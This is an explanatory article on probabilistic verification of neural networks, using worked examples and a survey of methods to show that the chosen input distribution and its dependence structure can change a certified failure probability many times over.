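# How the Assumed Input Distribution Changes the Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks

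## What does it mean to verify a network under a distribution of inputs?

Probabilistic verification of neural networks is a branch of formal verification that treats a network's inputs as random and calculates how likely the network is to break a stated requirement. The result is a probability, or lower and upper bounds on it, backed by a mathematical proof. Researchers have applied the method to networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, a controller for landing a rocket, and classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

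Every probabilistic verification result depends on an input distribution that somebody has to choose. People often choose independent uniform or Gaussian inputs, largely because they make the calculation easy. A different choice can change the result by a factor of ten or more for the same network and requirement, even when the network has only one neuron.

### Networks, specifications and failure sets

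A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed series of steps called layers. In the usual form, described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to every entry. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases, so the network is deterministic and all the randomness comes from its inputs.

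The example for what follows has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one neuron with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A specification is a condition that the network's output should meet, often only for certain inputs. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and turns data on the speed and course of two aircraft into steering advice. One specification is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. For the one-neuron network, the specification here is that y stays below 0.8, so any output of 0.8 or more is unsafe.

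The failure set is the set of inputs on which the network violates the specification, and its definition does not involve probability. Here y ≥ 0.8 exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, so the failure set is a small triangle in the unit square with corners at (0.8, 1), (1, 0.8) and (1, 1).

### From "never" to "rarely"

Worst-case verification attempts to prove that the failure set is empty, at least within some region of inputs. A single violating input is enough for a network to fail. The one-neuron network fails because the input (1, 1) gives y = 1. The problem is hard for realistic networks. Katz and colleagues show that it is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

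A negative answer also carries little information. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that once the worst-case approach finds a counterexample, it gives no idea of how robust the network is. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) add in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that nearby inputs are not all equally likely, and that a violation at a very unlikely input may be acceptable in practice. They limit this argument to settings without malice. If an attacker picks the inputs, the attacker will look for violations however rare they are, so the worst case is the right thing to examine.

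Probabilistic verification replaces "the failure set is empty" with "the failure probability is below a limit ε". Write A for the failure set and p for the probability density of the inputs. Then the definition that Webb and colleagues use is

failure probability = P(x lies in A) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over A.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same integral, under the name "probabilistic vulnerability". *PROVEN* (2018) studies a closely related probability for classifiers, that the predicted class keeps a higher score than a rival class when the input follows a given distribution.

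The network and the specification determine A in the integral, so retraining the network can change it. The analyst supplies p, which cannot be discovered by inspecting the network's weights. Webb and colleagues make this separation explicit by listing the "input model" as a separate component alongside the network and the property.

A failure probability is the failure rate in practice only if the input distribution p matches the inputs the network will receive. But p can be chosen in other ways. Webb and colleagues mention a uniform distribution over a small ball around one image, and they also allow an input model that reflects how damaging different violations would be. A failure probability of 0.02 could therefore mean that the network fails on 2% of the inputs it receives in use, or that it mislabels 2% of the volume of an artificial ball.

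Webb and colleagues treat an integral of exactly zero as the classical case of a formally verified network. This is nearly right, but a failure set can have probability zero without being empty. It may consist of isolated points, or the distribution may put no probability where the failures are, as in the one-neuron example below.

Some specifications involve several probabilities at once. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the example of demographic parity, a fairness condition which requires that the probability of a favourable decision for a disadvantaged group, divided by the same probability for an advantaged group, be at least some threshold, commonly 0.8. The input distribution is then a model of a whole population. The paper also notes that even with one probability and uniform inputs, the problem is #P-complete,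 which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions.

### One network, five answers

The marginal distribution of an input is its distribution taken alone. The joint distribution is the distribution of all inputs together, including how they depend on one another. If both inputs of the one-neuron network are uniform on [0, 1], the two marginals are fixed, but the failure probability also depends on how the inputs are related.

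Two inputs are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Their joint density is then the product of their marginal densities, so their joint distribution is called a product distribution. For two independent uniform inputs, the density is 1 everywhere on the square, so the failure probability equals the area of the triangle. The table compares this case with four others, and all its values come from simple arithmetic.

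| Inputs | Failure probability | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 0.02 | area of the triangle, 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 |
| Uniform, x₂ = x₁ | 0.1 | 2x₁ ≥ 1.8 requires x₁ ≥ 0.9 |
| Uniform, x₂ = 1 − x₁ | 0 | the sum is always 1, so y is always 0 |
| Uniform, worst possible dependence | 0.2 | see below |
| Triangular with peak at 0.5, independent | about 0.00107 | (2/3) × 0.2⁴ |

(When x₂ = x₁, all the probability sits on the diagonal of the square and no joint density exists. The failure probability is still the probability that the input lands in A; only the integral formula drops out.)

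Neither input exceeds 1, so the sum can reach 1.8 only if x₁ is at least 0.8, which happens with probability 0.2. The probability of an unsafe output therefore cannot exceed 0.2, however the inputs depend on each other. It equals 0.2 if x₂ = 1.8 − x₁ when x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ = x₁ otherwise. Subtracting x₁ from 1.8 maps the interval from 0.8 to 1 onto itself without stretching it, so x₂ is still uniform. Every draw with x₁ ≥ 0.8 then gives a sum of exactly 1.8 and an output of exactly 0.8, which is unsafe.

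This is a small case of a problem that the mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov posed, which is to find how far the distribution of a sum can vary when only the marginals are fixed. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace the first solutions to Makarov and Rüschendorf, who found them independently in 1982. The cumulative distribution function F₁(a) is the probability that x₁ is at most a, and F₂(b) is the probability that x₂ is at most b. Under the Makarov bound, the probability of a sum below 1.8 is at least the largest value of F₁(a) + F₂(b) − 1 over all pairs with a + b = 1.8. For uniform inputs that largest value is 0.8, so the probability of failure is at most 0.2, which agrees with the direct argument.

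Zhang and Richardson take care to separate bounds that some joint distribution attains from bounds that distributions can only approach, and the example sits right on that line. If only outputs strictly above 0.8 counted as unsafe, 0.2 would still be the best possible limit, but no joint distribution would reach it. (The top fifth of each input averages 0.9, so the sum cannot exceed 1.8 on every one of those draws.)

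To vary the dependence while the marginals stay put, one needs a way to write it down separately. A copula does this. It is a function C that joins given marginals into a joint distribution. By a theorem of Abe Sklar from 1959, every joint distribution of two inputs satisfies

P(x₁ ≤ a and x₂ ≤ b) = C(F₁(a), F₂(b))

for some copula C, and there is only one such C if both marginals are continuous. Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv. Inputs that are always equal have C(u, v) = min(u, v), and the opposed inputs with x₂ = 1 − x₁ have C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0). Every other copula lies between those last two functions, which carry the name Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. It would be natural to guess that every failure probability lies between the two corresponding values, 0 and 0.1. The guess is wrong, since the worst dependence gives 0.2 and its copula is neither of the two extremes.

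Correlation is a much cruder description of dependence, a single number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two inputs follow a straight line. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, call it a natural measure for Gaussian and other elliptically distributed variables, and use counterexamples to show that familiar beliefs about it fail for other distributions. The one-neuron network provides another counterexample. If the top fifth keeps its reversed pairing and the remaining four fifths are also reversed, with x₂ = 0.8 − x₁, both inputs are still uniform and their correlation is −0.04, which most people would read as no relationship. The failure probability is 0.2, ten times the value under independence.

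The last row of the table changes the marginals instead. A triangular density on [0, 1] rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at 0.5 and falls in a straight line back to zero at 1. It has the same range and mean as the uniform density but puts little probability near the ends, where this network fails, so the failure probability drops by a factor of about 19. Changes to the marginals and to the dependence can also cancel. When the inputs are triangular and always equal, the network fails with probability 0.02, the same as when they are uniform and independent. A failure probability therefore means little unless the input distribution is stated with it.

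### Proof and sampling

A certified bound is a proven lower or upper limit on the failure probability under a stated input distribution. In the earlier example with independent uniform inputs, the output is unsafe wherever both inputs are at least 0.9, a square with probability 0.01. Every unsafe pair of inputs lies in the square where both are at least 0.8, which has probability 0.04. The failure probability must therefore be between 0.01 and 0.04, even if nobody computes it exactly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do much the same for larger networks with Gaussian inputs. They collect regions they can prove safe and regions they can prove unsafe, and the gap between their two limits is the probability of the regions left undecided.

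The alternative is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each and count the violations. With 1,000 independent uniform draws, one expects about 20 violations. Exactly 20 would give an estimate of 0.02 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.011 to 0.029. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value, but any particular interval might not. Boetius and colleagues call methods of this kind "probably sound" and reserve "sound" for methods whose proofs always hold. They argue for sound methods in high-risk applications, though their own bounds have a small gap because their algorithm does not yet account for floating-point rounding errors.

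Sampling is least informative when failures are rare, which is where safety engineers need it most. With the triangular inputs, 1,000 draws produce about one failure on average, and about a third of such runs would produce none. A run without failures supports only an upper limit of about 0.003 at 95 percent confidence, nearly three times the true value. Webb and colleagues use a method that estimates rare failure probabilities in stages, but it also stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a preset threshold. They acknowledge that finding a violation proves that violations exist, while finding none supports only a statistical statement. Sampling requires only drawing inputs and running the network, so it works on networks that are too large for proof.

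### Randomness, ignorance and loose bounds

Three different uncertainties surround a number like 0.02, and they are easy to confuse because each can appear as a probability or an interval.

The failure probability measures aleatory uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and uniform, two runs in a hundred will fail on average, and neither more data nor more computation will change that.

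An analyst who does not know the input distribution faces epistemic uncertainty. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, observe that in realistic applications the marginals may be only partly specified and the assumptions about dependence "heuristic or unjustified". They warn that using a single precise distribution then creates false confidence. Someone who is sure of the uniform marginals in the example but knows nothing about dependence can defend only the range from 0 to 0.2. Risk analysts faced this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, summarized ways to bring information about dependence, or the lack of it, into an assessment.

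Verification papers tend to deal with this ignorance by assuming a conventional distribution. Li and colleagues adopt Gaussian noise because it is the most popular model in practice. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown distribution is "likely to be the common case" and propose a proof for some standard distribution, from which one can "still infer useful information". Such a proof may be useful for comparing two networks on equal terms, for instance, but it does not establish a limit for the real distribution.

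More computation tightens loose bounds. The interval from 0.01 to 0.04 above is wide only because the two squares fit the triangle poorly. If the larger square is cut into quarters, the quarter farthest from (1, 1) is safe except for a single corner point of probability zero, so the upper limit falls to 0.03. Quartering the two squares that remain undecided narrows the interval to 0.015–0.025. Further cuts narrow it toward 0.02, just as more samples narrow a confidence interval.

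The width of the interval from 0.015 to 0.025 reflects only the computation the algorithm has not finished for independent uniform inputs, so the interval may not contain the failure rate in operation. If the two inputs are always equal, for example, the network fails one time in ten, which is outside every interval in the sequence.

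## How do verification methods use the input distribution?

The failure probability is an integral over the failure set, and nobody can write down the failure set of a network with hundreds of neurons. Most verification methods therefore cover the input space with simpler regions, determine which are safe, and add up probabilities. The shape of the regions largely determines which input distributions a method can handle. The probability of a box is easy to calculate if the inputs are independent, while regions with slanted sides suit Gaussian inputs. One family of methods instead propagates the distribution through the network layer by layer, and can give wrong results even when the inputs are independent.

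### Branch and bound over boxes

Boetius and colleagues start with a single box that contains every possible input, and with the trivial limits 0 and 1 on the probability they want. For a failure probability, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each selected box.
3. Add the probability of every certainly unsafe box to the lower limit, and subtract the probability of every certainly safe box from the upper limit.
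4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input and return to step 1.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to carry out step 2. It passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. For example, if both inputs to the one-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) lie between 0.8 and 1, their sum lies between 1.6 and 2, so y lies between 0.6 and 1. The safety limit of 0.8 falls inside that range, so this box of inputs stays undecided. On the smaller box where both inputs are at least 0.9, y lies between 0.8 and 1, so every input in it is unsafe. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, a tighter technique that bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs instead of constants.

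The input distribution plays no part in step 2, because whether a box is safe depends only on the network and the specification. The distribution sets the order of work in step 1 and supplies the numbers in step 3. For a product distribution of continuous inputs, those numbers are products of one-dimensional terms:

P(box) = [F₁(b₁) − F₁(a₁)] × … × [Fₙ(bₙ) − Fₙ(aₙ)]

Here input i runs from aᵢ to bᵢ and Fᵢ is its cumulative distribution function.

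Because the method uses the distribution so late, an analyst can keep the decided boxes and recompute their probabilities under a different distribution. In the earlier example, the boxes gave limits of 0.015 and 0.025 for independent uniform inputs. Simple arithmetic on the same boxes gives the following limits for the other cases.

| Inputs | Limits from the same boxes | Exact failure probability |
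|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Triangular, independent | 0.00065 to 0.00175 | about 0.00107 |
| Uniform, x₂ = x₁ | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform, worst possible dependence | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

All four intervals are correct, but the last is useless. Cutting the boxes further would not improve it, because the worst dependence puts a fifth of the probability exactly on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.8, the edge of the failure set, and boxes along that line stay undecided however small they get. To prove that their limits converge, Boetius and colleagues assume that the boundary has probability zero and that continuous inputs have a density, which rules out such cases. Their proof that the limits are valid at every step uses neither assumption.

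The method also handles unbounded inputs, such as Gaussian ones. It cuts an input that is unbounded in both directions at zero, then places each further cut roughly twice as far from zero as the last, until the remaining tail is so improbable that step 1 no longer selects it.

For a specification with several probabilities, such as demographic parity, the algorithm bounds each one and combines the bounds. Suppose the rate of favourable decisions is between 0.30 and 0.32 for the disadvantaged group and between 0.35 and 0.36 for the advantaged group. The ratio of the first rate to the second is then at least 0.30/0.36, or about 0.83, so the algorithm can prove that it is above a threshold of 0.8 without knowing either rate exactly. FairSquare, an older fairness verifier, also adds up the probabilities of boxes but needs more computation to find the boxes. On the problems that both tools solved,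 Boetius and colleagues report a median time of 4 seconds for this algorithm and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

### Choosing better boxes

Li and colleagues look for the edge of the failure set before splitting a region, because cutting every box in half wastes effort on regions far from that edge. They take the most probable undecided region and run the network on random points inside it, some drawn from the input distribution and some uniformly. If both safe and unsafe outputs turn up, they collect a new set of points, discard most of those whose outputs are far from the safety limit, and fit a regression tree to the remaining points. The tree splits the data repeatedly, each time by a threshold on one input, so its leaves are boxes, and its cuts tend to follow the edge. CROWN then checks each leaf.

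The method uses the random points only to choose where to cut. CROWN proves the limits, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but cannot make the limits wrong. Li and colleagues call the resulting boxes probabilistic hulls and calculate their probabilities from the Gaussian error function, one input at a time. They begin with a large bounded region that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. The rest stays undecided, which widens the interval slightly but keeps it valid.

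On versions of the ACAS Xu networks with a different activation function, the hulls gave tighter limits in less time than basic branch and bound. However, this baseline always halved the longest side of a box. Boetius and colleagues found that another rule, which estimates how much each cut would tighten the bounds, works better in practice. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for cutting near the edge than for the hulls outperforming the full algorithm of Boetius and colleagues.

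### What dependence costs

Under a product distribution, the probability of a box with n inputs takes 2n values of one-dimensional functions, and cutting the box along one input changes only one factor. Without independence, the general formula adds and subtracts the joint cumulative distribution function at all 2ⁿ corners of the box. With two uniform inputs and a copula C, the square where both inputs are at least 0.9 has probability

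1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9).

That is 0.01 for independent inputs and 0.1 for equal inputs. Four corners are easy to handle, but the number doubles with each added input. The rocket-landing controller that Li and colleagues tested has nine inputs, so each box has 512 corners. For a small greyscale image with 784 pixels, each box would have about 10²³⁶.

Some dependent distributions avoid this difficulty. Boetius and colleagues require only a closed-form formula for the probability of a box, and independence is one of several ways to get one. A mixture, which is a weighted average of simpler distributions, has such a formula if its components do, because its box probability is the weighted average of theirs. Mixing two product distributions usually produces dependent inputs, so mixtures can model dependence with little computation.

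A Bayesian network, which gives each variable a distribution conditional on its parents, can also work. For example, if age depends on sex, the probability of a box is the sum of P(sex) × P(age in the box's range, given sex) over the sexes that the box allows. When the parent is continuous, the sum becomes an integral that may have no closed form, so how easily the probability can be computed depends on the network's structure.

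There is no closed formula for the probability that a correlated Gaussian input lies in a box. Boetius and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a vector x of independent standard Gaussian variables. The linear map z = Ax + μ turns x into a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix AAᵀ. They put this map in front of the network and verify the combined network with x as its input. For example, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and a neuron that adds them calculates 1.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The combined network's weights now account for the correlation, and the original network's first layer can absorb the map without becoming larger.

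Li and colleagues do the equivalent with their hulls, which become slanted boxes in the original input space. A condition on one original input, such as z₂ being at most 1, becomes a condition on a combination of the new inputs, so upright boxes fit it less well. The approach also relies on the fact that a linear map of Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The same map would change the marginals of uniform variables as well as their dependence.

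Boetius and colleagues also allow linear restrictions on the inputs. If only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 can occur, they bound the probability that an input satisfies the restriction and causes a failure, then divide by the probability that an input satisfies the restriction. Such a restriction makes x₁ and x₂ dependent even if they were independent before, because a large x₁ forces a small x₂.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

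Boxes become impractical for images, where hundreds or thousands of inputs vary at once. The alternative is to replace the network with a linear function. Let f(x) be a safety margin that is positive when the output is safe, and suppose CROWN finds a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds f(x) on the inputs considered. Whenever the linear function is positive the network is safe, so

P(f(x) > 0) ≥ P(a·x + b > 0).

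If the input x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then a·x + b is a single Gaussian variable with mean a·μ + b and variance aᵀΣa. One lookup in a normal table then gives the probability that it exceeds a threshold, even if the inputs are correlated.

PROVEN introduced this approach to probabilistic verification. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) write that PROVEN covers Gaussian noise and sub-Gaussian noise with bounded support. Sub-Gaussian means that large values are at least as rare as for some Gaussian variable. They say the method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of bounded variables falls far from its mean. The standard form of the inequality requires the variables to be independent. They also point out that PROVEN cannot refine its bounds, so if one linear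 function fits the network poorly, the certified bound stays loose.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) adds the missing refinement. It picks a neuron whose preactivation (the value that enters the ReLU) could be positive or negative and splits the problem into two branches, one for each sign. The neuron is linear within each branch, so the linear bounds become tighter. The algorithm bounds the probability of each branch, adds up the results, and next splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds. After enough splits, every ReLU is linear and the gap disappears.

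The one-neuron network needs a single split. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative, the output is 0, which is safe. Otherwise the output equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the network fails when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. The method finds this whole triangular failure region at once, while boxes can only approximate it. The method must then calculate P(x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8), which is harder than calculating the probability of a box.

In general, each branch has a set of linear inequalities that the input must satisfy, and its probability is the chance that all of them hold. Independence helps much less than with boxes because the inequalities share inputs. Even independent Gaussian inputs lead to a joint probability for correlated Gaussian variables. Correlated inputs change the covariance matrix but not the type of calculation. For other distributions, Wang and Tsiotras propose numerical integration or random sampling.

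The experiments use sampling in the Gaussian case as well, because the exact calculation takes too long in many dimensions. The algorithm is sound in theory, but the published results are statistical estimates, nearly always with confidence above 99.99%, rather than certified bounds. The experiments also test only whether the network is safe with probability at least 0.95, so they do not show how the method would perform when failures are as rare as one in a million.

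Which kind of splitting works better depends on the number of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras gave each method two minutes per problem. For an MNIST digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob solved every problem, while box splitting and PROVEN each solved 23%. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, box splitting solved 92% and BaB-prob 48%.

ProbStar, a tool from 2023, handles Gaussian inputs by splitting the input set until every ReLU's input has a fixed sign on each piece. It represents sets of inputs as stars. A star is a set of points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and ProbStar gives these coefficients a Gaussian distribution. A linear layer changes only the centre c and the vectors v. When a ReLU's input can take either sign on a star, ProbStar splits the star in two and adds an inequality to each half. This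 propagation is exact, but the probability that a Gaussian variable satisfies the final inequalities must again be estimated numerically.

The number of stars can grow very quickly, and Li and colleagues note that the approach is limited to ReLU networks. In their tests on the rocket-landing controller, which has nine inputs, both methods dropped regions with probability below 0.001 to save time. ProbStar left between 0.36 and 0.83 of the probability undecided, and the hulls left between 0.08 and 0.65.

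### Integrating any density

Kofnov and colleagues allow almost any joint density over the inputs, including one where the inputs are dependent, provided the inputs stay inside a bounded box. They bound the output's cumulative distribution function, which gives bounds on the failure probability for every safety limit at once.

A ReLU network divides its inputs into flat-sided regions and is linear on each. Kofnov and colleagues take the part of each region where the output is at most a given value and cut it into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). They integrate the input density over these simplices to get the probability that the output is at most that value. The result is exact if the density is piecewise polynomial, because a polynomial can be integrated exactly over a simplex. For any other density, they integrate one piecewise polynomial that lies above it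 and another that lies below it, which gives upper and lower bounds on the probability. For activation functions such as tanh, they first enclose the network between two ReLU networks.

The triangular inputs from the earlier example show both cases. On the failure triangle, their joint density is 16(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), a polynomial whose integral is 16 × 0.2⁴/24, or about 0.00107. A cruder calculation replaces the density with its smallest and largest values on the triangle, 0 and 0.16. The triangle has area 0.02, so the failure probability must lie between 0 and 0.0032. Cutting the triangle into smaller pieces and using the smallest and largest density on each piece brings these bounds closer together.

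Unlike the box method, this method approximates the input distribution as well as the network, and both approximations widen the gap between its two limits. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of linear regions can grow like the width of the widest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. The experiments let at most three inputs vary. The average gap between the limits ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076 across the test cases. The limits are much tighter where the cumulative distribution function is nearly flat, so these averages are a poor guide to how well the method would bound rare failures.

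### Carrying the distribution through the layers

*Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses the characteristic function of the input distribution and does not divide the input space. The characteristic function of a random vector x is the average of exp(i t·x), where i is the imaginary unit and t is a vector of frequencies. It determines the distribution completely and exists for every distribution, including the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. Methods based on means and variances therefore cannot handle Cauchy inputs.

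A linear layer y = Wx + b changes the characteristic function by a simple rule:

φ_y(t) = exp(i t·b) φ_x(Wᵀt)

This rule is exact for any joint distribution. The formula for a ReLU handles one neuron at a time, so after the first ReLU layer the method has a separate distribution for each neuron but no information about how the neurons vary together.

The next linear layer adds up weighted neurons, so the algorithm multiplies their characteristic functions. This is generally valid only if the neurons are independent, but the paper states the rule without this condition. Tsiotras, who also worked on that paper, later wrote with Wang that the method assumes independent neurons.

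In practice the algorithm multiplies from the first layer on to save computation, so it uses only the marginals of the inputs and discards their copula. It would return the same probability for two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 as for two independent inputs with the same marginals.

### Independent inputs, dependent neurons

Restricting the method to independent inputs does not solve this problem, because neurons that read the same inputs depend on one another. The smallest example has only one input, x, uniform on [0, 1], and two neurons:

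h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive for any input. Suppose the next layer computes h₁ − h₂, which equals x − 0.5, and the network fails when this is at least 0.45. The failure probability is 0.05. A method that uses the right distribution for each of h₁ and h₂ but treats them as independent gets about 0.026, roughly half the true value, and would wrongly certify that the failure probability is at most 0.03.

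If the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ instead, with the same limit of 0.45, the true failure probability is 0.10, but assuming independence gives about 0.20. The assumption can overestimate or underestimate the failure probability, so a fixed safety margin can't correct for the error.

The assumption that neurons in a layer are uncorrelated is less plausible for larger layers. Two preactivations w·x and v·x have covariance wᵀΣv, where Σ is the input covariance, and this is zero only for special pairs of weight vectors. With two inputs, at most two neurons in the first layer can be mutually uncorrelated. Pilipovsky and colleagues test a network with two Gaussian inputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, so many pairs of neurons in its first layer must be correlated.

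It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy on the paper's networks. The plots show a close match with sampling for most neurons, but in one trial with Cauchy inputs, the paper's method gave a 23.6% probability of a safe output and sampling gave 27.9%. With 10,000 samples, the sampling error is typically about half a percentage point. The paper attributes the gap to the numerical resolution of its calculation and does not discuss independence. The two causes cannot be separated using the published figures.

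Ignoring dependence between neurons when computing probabilities can make a certificate false. Region-based methods avoid this problem because they apply the distribution only to the inputs. Their bounds on the network may still ignore dependence, but this only makes the bounds looser. For example, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for both h₁ and h₂, and so a range of 0 to 1 for their sum. The sum never exceeds 0.5, so this range is wider than necessary, but it still contains every value that can occur.

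### Which distributions each method accepts

| Method | Distributions admitted in theory | Distributions used in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Box splitting (Boetius and colleagues) | Any with a closed formula for boxes, including suitable products, mixtures and Bayesian networks; Gaussian with any covariance, through a linear map | Independent inputs and two Bayesian networks (2–3 inputs); uniform (5 inputs); Bayesian networks (1–8 inputs) |
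| PROVEN | Gaussian, and sub-Gaussian with bounded support, according to Kofnov and colleagues | Gaussian noise, in the comparison by Wang and Tsiotras |
| BaB-prob (Wang and Tsiotras) | Any, with integration or sampling where no formula exists; Gaussian with any covariance is the convenient case | Gaussian noise around a fixed input |
| ProbStar | Gaussian | Gaussian, in the comparison by Li and colleagues |
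| Probabilistic hulls (Li and colleagues) | Gaussian with any full-rank covariance | Gaussian |
| Characteristic functions (Pilipovsky and colleagues) | Any joint distribution for the first linear layer on paper; product distributions in the algorithm | Two Cauchy inputs; two uncorrelated Gaussian inputs |
| Bounds on the output distribution (Kofnov and colleagues) | Any piecewise continuous, bounded joint density on a bounded box | Beta inputs; Gaussian noise on one input; Gaussian mixtures on 1–3 inputs |

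The methods could handle a much broader range of distributions (middle column) than they have been tested on (right-hand column). Several could handle dependent inputs, but the clearest tests of this, on the Bayesian networks of Boetius and colleagues and the Gaussian mixtures of Kofnov and colleagues, have at most eight random inputs. The experiments on images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, use Gaussian noise.

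Every method in the table also needs one fully specified distribution. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) instead requires a specification to hold under every distribution in a chosen set.

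## How much does replacing a uniform distribution change the result?

If the inputs stay independent and only their marginals change, the effect on the failure probability depends mainly on where the failure set lies. In a small network where the probability can be computed exactly, replacing uniform inputs with bell-shaped ones on the same ranges divides it by about 4 for a common failure and by about 30 for a rarer one.

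There is less evidence for larger networks. Researchers have verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks under both uniform and non-uniform input distributions, but the most precise figures for each come from different networks.

### The appeal of uniform inputs

Under a uniform distribution, the probability of a region is its share of the volume. The failure probability is then the fraction of possible inputs that violate the specification, so it seems to need no assumptions. Researchers call this fraction the violation rate and the problem of computing it #DNN verification. Boetius and colleagues treat this problem as the special case of probabilistic verification with uniform inputs.

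Some tools handle only uniform input distributions. ProVe_SLR computes the violation rate exactly, which can take many hours. ε-ProVe, a faster tool from 2024, gives an upper limit on the rate that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. That confidence accounts for errors in the tool's random procedure, but not for the possibility that the real inputs aren't uniform.

The principle of indifference, an old philosophical argument, also supports uniform inputs. It gives equal probability to cases that one has no reason to tell apart. This works well for the six faces of a die, but for a continuous input the resulting distribution depends on the choice of coordinates.

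### Uniform in which coordinates?

Suppose an analyst knows only that an intruder aircraft is within a distance R. If the distance is uniform between 0 and R, the intruder is closer than R/10 with probability 0.1. If its position is uniform over the disc of radius R, the probability is the area of the small disc divided by the area of the large one:

(R/10)² / R² = 0.01

The two distributions give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, even though both look like a fair description of knowing nothing. For an intruder closer than R/100, the probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred.

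A uniform position and a uniform distance give different results because a ring of a given width covers more area the farther out it lies. In a disc of radius R, a uniform position gives the distance r a density of 2r/R², which rises linearly from zero, while a uniform distance has the constant density 1/R. In general, a change of coordinates keeps a uniform distribution uniform only if it stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. Converting feet to metres or rescaling each network input linearly to a standard range does this, but replacing a distance by its logarithm does not.

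The ACAS Xu networks receive the intruder's position as a distance and an angle, so a uniform input distribution makes the distance uniform. This makes near-collisions much more common than a uniform position would. The choice matters less for distant intruders. If a ring's outer radius is 10% larger than its inner radius, a uniform position makes the probability density of the distance only 10% higher at the outer edge than at the inner edge. Real air traffic has routes and separation rules, so it need not follow either distribution.

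### A two-layer network with exact answers

Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to solve by hand. Its inputs are x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂

The network fails when y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2 both hold. Goubault and Putot also bound the probability of each condition separately, so their results can be checked against exact values.

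The simpler condition, y₂ ≥ 2, holds exactly when x₁ ≥ 1, whatever the value of x₂. If both neurons are positive, x₂ cancels and y₂ = 2x₁, so y₂ ≥ 2 means x₁ ≥ 1. If only one is positive, x₁ is at most |x₂| and y₂ = x₁ + |x₂|. Since |x₂| never exceeds 1, this sum reaches 2 only when x₁ and |x₂| are both 1.

If x₁ is uniform on [−2, 2], the probability is 0.25. With their finest division of the inputs, Goubault and Putot bound it between 0.25 and 0.251.

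They also try a Gaussian truncated to the same range. For their larger benchmarks, they centre each Gaussian on the middle of the range and set its standard deviation to a sixth of the range's width. The same rule gives x₁ a standard deviation of 2/3, so x₁ ≥ 1 is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This has probability 0.067, which agrees with their limits of 0.066 and 0.067 and is about a quarter of the probability under the uniform distribution.

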